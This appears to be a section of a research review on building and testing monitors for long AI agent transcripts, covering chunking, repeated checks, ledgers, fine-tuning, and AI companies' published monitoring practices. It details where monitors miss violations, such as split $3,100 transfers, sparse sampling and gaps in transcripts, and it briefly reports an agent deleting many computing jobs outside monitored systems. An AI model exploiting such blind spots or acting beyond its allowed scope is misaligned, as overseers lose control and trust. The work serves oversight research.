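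In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs, nearly six per log on average. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at giving both the location and the type of each error. Naming an exact location is a stricter test than raising a flag, so a model with this score could still be somewhat useful as a monitor. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Neither TRAIL nor Who&When presents the same log at several lengths, so the low scores can't be attributed to length. Who&When also has no successful runs on which to count false alarms, so its scores can't be converted into J.

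## Designing a monitor for long transcripts

Someone reviewing long agent sessions can't shorten them, but can change how much the monitor reads at once, how often it reads, what it looks for and how it is trained. Researchers have tried all of these. Most of these changes raise the catch rate, but several also raise false alarms, so J is a better measure of them than the catch rate alone.

### Splitting the text into chunks

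If harmless text dilutes the evidence, showing the model less text at a time may help. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues cut each input into consecutive chunks of 64 to 512 words and ran the guardrail on every chunk separately. If it flagged any chunk, they counted the whole input as unsafe.

They also tried sharpening the guardrail's attention without splitting the input. Sharpening takes the small set of heads that attend most consistently to unsafe text and divides their attention scores by a number below 1 before the model turns the scores into weights. Dividing by 0.5, for example, doubles the gaps between scores.

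The table shows averages over six guardrails. The sharpening column uses the setting that worked best on long inputs.

| Input length (words) | F1, whole input | F1, sharpened attention | F1, 256-word chunks | False alarm rate, 256-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 83% | 84% | 82% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 74% | 80% | 79% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 60% | 74% | 79% | 28% |
| 16,384 | 49% | 65% | 78% | 39% |
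| 32,768 | 40% | 56% | 78% | 45% |

Chunking almost removes the effect of length on F1, but at the longest length the guardrails flag 45% of safe inputs with chunking, compared with about 16% when they process the input whole. Much of this increase in false positives doesn't show up in F1 because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe, far more than in ordinary use.

The F1 scores and false alarm rates imply rough values of J. At 32,768 words, J is about 0.13 for the whole input, 0.20 with 64-word chunks, 0.32 with 128, 0.40 with 256 and 0.45 with 512. Compared with the whole input, 64-word chunks nearly double F1 but add little discrimination. Chen and colleagues chose chunk sizes by F1, which was highest with 256-word chunks at this length. J is highest with the longest chunks they tested, and longer ones might do better still.

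Their full system picks a setting for each input length and keeps any "unsafe" verdict that the guardrail gave on the whole input. Over five test sets, chunking raised the average score by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13. The gains from chunking ranged from 40 points for two Nemotron guardrails to 2 for Qwen3Guard and none for PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs fairly well.

At the longest length, the chunking system processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single call, and the sharpening system 1.8 times as many. Over all lengths, sharpening raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 22%, while chunking raised it to 29%. But sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so a customer can't use it on a closed commercial model.

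### How false alarms add up

Since one flagged chunk is enough to flag the transcript, every chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of clean chunks, and its mistakes are independent, the share of clean transcripts with n chunks that it flags is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a 1% false alarm rate per chunk, the monitor flags about 39% of clean 50-chunk transcripts (1 − 0.99^50). Lowering that to 1% would require a false alarm rate of 0.02% per chunk.

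A threshold strict enough to achieve this would also miss more problems. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a monitor that catches 90% of bad chunks at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 53% at a 0.02% rate. Chunking is therefore worthwhile only if reading shorter pieces makes the monitor enough better at telling bad chunks from good ones to make up for the problems missed at the stricter threshold.

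The formula overestimates how many transcripts will have false alarms when chunks resemble one another, because the false alarms then cluster in the same transcripts. However, even very clean text produces some false alarms. In *LongGuard*, increasing the number of 256-word chunks from 1 to 128 raised the false-alarm rate from 14% to 45%, which implies that the guardrails wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the added chunks. Those chunks were screened Wikipedia text, and real agent transcripts have had no such screening.

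### Problems that no single chunk contains

Chunking can separate the $180 refund from the policy or from the manager's approval. Repeating the policy in the instructions for every chunk would fix the first problem, but the approval could still be missing. Overlapping the chunks helps only if the relevant steps are close together.

Some violations consist of steps that each look acceptable. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the agent makes three transfers of $3,100 instead of one prohibited transfer of $9,500, with ordinary messages in between. A monitor that reviews one transfer at a time cannot add them up.

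*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running score across an agent's steps. In one example, a computer-using agent finished adjusting a volume slider at step 4 but carried on with plausible-looking confirmation steps. None of these was severe enough to trigger an alarm on its own, but the accumulated score reached 0.21 at step 6, just over the threshold of 0.20. This is a selected case with a narrow margin, so it doesn't show how reliably a running score works.

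### Checking again as the transcript grows

A monitor can also read the whole transcript so far at several points in the session. It then sees each action near the end of the input, without losing the earlier history. Martin and Roger tested this in *Classifier Context Rot* by cutting transcripts off after each action and giving the monitor everything up to the cut. To save money, they also tried using only a sample of the cuts. More frequent checks helped the monitors catch harmful actions.

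False alarms also add up over repeated checks, but this should happen more slowly than with separate chunks, because consecutive checks share most of their text and will tend to produce the same errors.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that checking a model's reasoning for errors after each step can work slightly worse than reading the completed text once. Monitors that checked after each step had a balanced accuracy of 61.4% (J = 0.23) and missed 42% of the errors, compared with 63.7% (J = 0.27) and 38% for a single reading. With step-by-step checks, false alarm rates ranged from 3% for Claude Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method.

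The two studies are compatible if repeated checks help mainly when a monitor reading the whole transcript at once would have to find the problem among hundreds of thousands of tokens. A monitor that checks early also can't use evidence from later steps, which matters more when judging an argument than when judging a dangerous command.

Rereading the transcript from the start at every check is expensive. Checking an 800,000-token session every 50,000 tokens this way takes 16 calls and 6.8 million input tokens, 8.5 times as many as one reading at the end. If prompt caching cuts the price of repeated text to a tenth, the 16 calls cost as much as 1.4 million ordinary tokens, or 1.75 times one reading, not counting storage. This assumes the provider keeps the text cached between checks.

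### Reminders within the transcript

Martin and Roger noticed that monitors could spot an obvious harmful action if the transcript stopped immediately after it. This suggested inserting a reminder after every tool call to tell the monitor to look for harmful actions. This remedy uses less compute because the monitor reads the transcript only once.

The reminders helped monitors catch the obvious actions, but not the subtle ones when 300,000 tokens of ordinary work came before and after. A reminder repeats the instruction at the right place but adds no information about the action, so it may do little for a problem that takes some thought to recognise. Reminders could also make a monitor more likely to flag anything unusual, so anyone who adds them should measure false alarms again.

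### Extracting the facts before judging them

Yang and colleagues divided the monitor's job between two models. The first reads the full transcript and fills in a short form, which they call a ledger. For a payment, the ledger might record whom the user asked the agent to pay and whom it paid. The second model sees only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap rose from about zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. All seven models got better at checking whether the agent had obeyed a user's restriction, but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex checks.

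However, the first model had help that the original monitor lacked. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate ledger for each kind of violation, specifying exactly what to check, and three of the four ledgers ended with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. The second model's scorecard scored an explicit PASS as 1 and an explicit FAIL as 4. If the second model followed the scorecard, the suspicion gap would be three times the first model's J, so a gap of 1.5 would mean a J of 0.5.

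For those three violations, then, the first model did most of the judging while reading the full transcript. The improvement may come mainly from asking a specific question. Giving the original single monitor the same question would show how much the second stage adds.

The fourth ledger, for the split transfers, listed the payments without a verdict. Its neutral wording prevented the refusals that had left some monitors with no score, but the second model sometimes gave these violations low scores. Three $3,100 transfers look ordinary without the information that a $9,500 transfer was prohibited, so the second model needs the relevant rule as well as the facts.

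Xu found the same in the test for leaks of another customer's data. Monitors that were given the customer's true details but not told to compare them with the reply averaged 68.2% accuracy. When they were also told to make the comparison, all six models scored 100%.

An extraction step can also leave out problems that its designers didn't anticipate. Xu measured this by having monitors compare two runs of the same request. Monitors that compared only the field the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because the wording varies harmlessly between runs.

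Still, monitors given selected excerpts have often outperformed monitors given everything, according to *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*

### Training a monitor

Most of the monitors described so far are general models with a prompt. Martin and Roger also tried fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens. For their first training set, they inserted a generated one-line harmful action into real transcripts and used the same instructions as in the tests. The model became much better at finding obvious inserted actions, but its improvement on subtle ones was not statistically significant. They suspect it mainly learned to notice commands that look out of place.

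The second training set closely resembled the refund example. It contained generated logs, such as a company's record of approved spending, with a policy stating which employees needed approval for which transactions. Training on these logs made the model slightly better at the obvious actions but worse at the subtle ones. Making the logs more varied didn't help.

Training transfers better between different kinds of harm. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models to answer with a single token whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. They then asked the models whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. The models' AUC improved 75% as much as it did for models trained directly on agent transcripts.

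The same training also helped when the models reasoned before answering, although the training examples contained no reasoning. It raised Qwen3-8B's AUC in this mode from 0.84 to 0.94. Models trained as classifiers also left out fewer dangerous actions when they summarised a transcript, which matters for any monitor that summarises a transcript before judging it.

The trained models sometimes followed the pattern of their training instead of the prompt. A model trained on cyberattacks also flagged misinformation and chemical harm when asked only about cyberattacks. Another model kept answering yes for harmful conversations when asked whether the user was French. General instruction training largely fixed both problems.

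The order of training matters because each classification example teaches the model through a single token. In one experiment, the training data included 3,000 such tokens and about 800 million tokens of ordinary answers. Shuffling the two kinds of data together lost most of the benefit, while putting the classification training first preserved it. These experiments compare tasks, not transcript lengths, so a monitor trained this way still needs testing on long sessions.

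### Testing a monitor before relying on it

The basic test is the paired design described at the start, with each item and its clean twin shown both standalone and embedded. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) held the task fixed while varying the context length. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on gpt-5.4-mini, carried out the same code audit with the same 24 checks on its output. It passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context and 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With only ten runs at each length, this difference has a p-value of about 0.07, so a real test needs more runs. A test of a monitor also needs clean twins, which this study didn't need because it examined an agent's own work.

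Asking a model is not enough to confirm that the twins differ only in the defect. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that allowed such a comparison, so a monitor could have scored well by always suspecting the larger or later value. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

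The test should cover several transcript lengths, up to the longest sessions the monitor will read, and place the defect at several positions at each length. If the defect is an added action, removing it leaves the same clean transcript wherever it was placed, so one set of clean transcripts per length is enough. That set has to be fairly large, because showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts with no false alarms.

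The surrounding text also affects the result. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested how well models retrieve a value from inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens, with either neutral filler or statements in the same format as the evidence. Adding one statement that gave a conflicting value for the requested item made the loss 9 to 110 times larger. But in *LongGuard*, filler on the same topic did slightly less harm than random filler. Tests of a refund monitor should therefore include both related filler, such as other refunds and approvals, and unrelated work, because results with one kind don't predict results with the other.

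Averages can hide changes in individual verdicts, as they can with batches. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that added context improves some answers and worsens others while overall accuracy stays about the same. The test should therefore record which verdicts change when context is added, and compare their number with the number that change when the same input is run twice.

A report of the results also has to state the unit of review. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) divides this into the view, meaning what the monitor sees at each decision, and the cadence, meaning when it decides. A monitor that reads only the latest message and one that rereads everything can have the same cadence but very different views. The benchmark also records where the first flag occurs:

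t* = the earliest decision point at which the suspicion score reaches the threshold

If the test doesn't record t*, the step where the problem occurs, a monitor that wrongly flags step 3 and misses the unapproved refund at step 200 gets credit for a catch. Recording t* lets the test count earlier flags as false alarms and measure how long the monitor takes to flag the problem.

Planted errors have a known right answer, but a monitor can learn to spot planted actions without improving at much else, as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did. A test therefore also needs natural errors from real sessions, and people have to label some of the sessions the monitor passed to find what it missed. If one session in 500 contains a breach, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about two. It is more efficient to label a larger share of the sessions with high suspicion scores and a smaller share of the rest,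 then weight the results to correct for the difference.

### What AI companies have published about their own monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe offline monitoring, in which a model reviews internal agents' actions after they have taken effect. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI used such a system in its standard internal deployments. After each session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

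According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic uses one monitor that reads only a model's output and another that also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
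| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers.

An agent's prompt normally includes the history of its session, so reviewing a sample of later calls works like the repeated checks that Martin and Roger tested. Suppose Anthropic samples each call independently and the history stays in the prompt. An action followed by ten consequential calls would have a 96% chance of appearing in at least one reviewed call at the 25% rate, but even 100 later calls would give only an 18% chance at the 0.2% rate. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

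Some activity had no monitoring. In one case, an agent outside the monitored systems deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) combines the practices of several laboratories into one description. In one of the two designs it describes, a single leading model monitors almost all internal coding traffic, and the exceptions are mostly custom or local setups. This broad coverage avoids the gaps that sampling leaves, but it doesn't make the monitor better at reading a long session.

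*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, found that neither company had published enough for outsiders to judge how well its monitoring works. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged constructed examples of harmful behaviour, but not how many of those examples reached a human reviewer after the later filters. Losses compound across these stages. If a monitor flags 80% of the examples, the filter keeps 70% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of what they see, the company responds to only about 45% of the examples. Anthropic similarly amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that adversarial testing had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

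OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every session that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of constructed examples that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks that the examples resemble real incidents. Anthropic's sampling rates partly provide the first of these figures. But without the volume of each kind of traffic, outsiders can't calculate the overall share, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) still lists as something developers don't disclose.

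Transcripts can also be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers (the isolated environments the agents ran in) had reset or runs had ended early.

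GovAI's five recommendations don't include reporting results by session length. Martin and Roger's monitors did much worse on long transcripts, so a company could follow all five and still report a catch rate that doesn't apply to its longest sessions.
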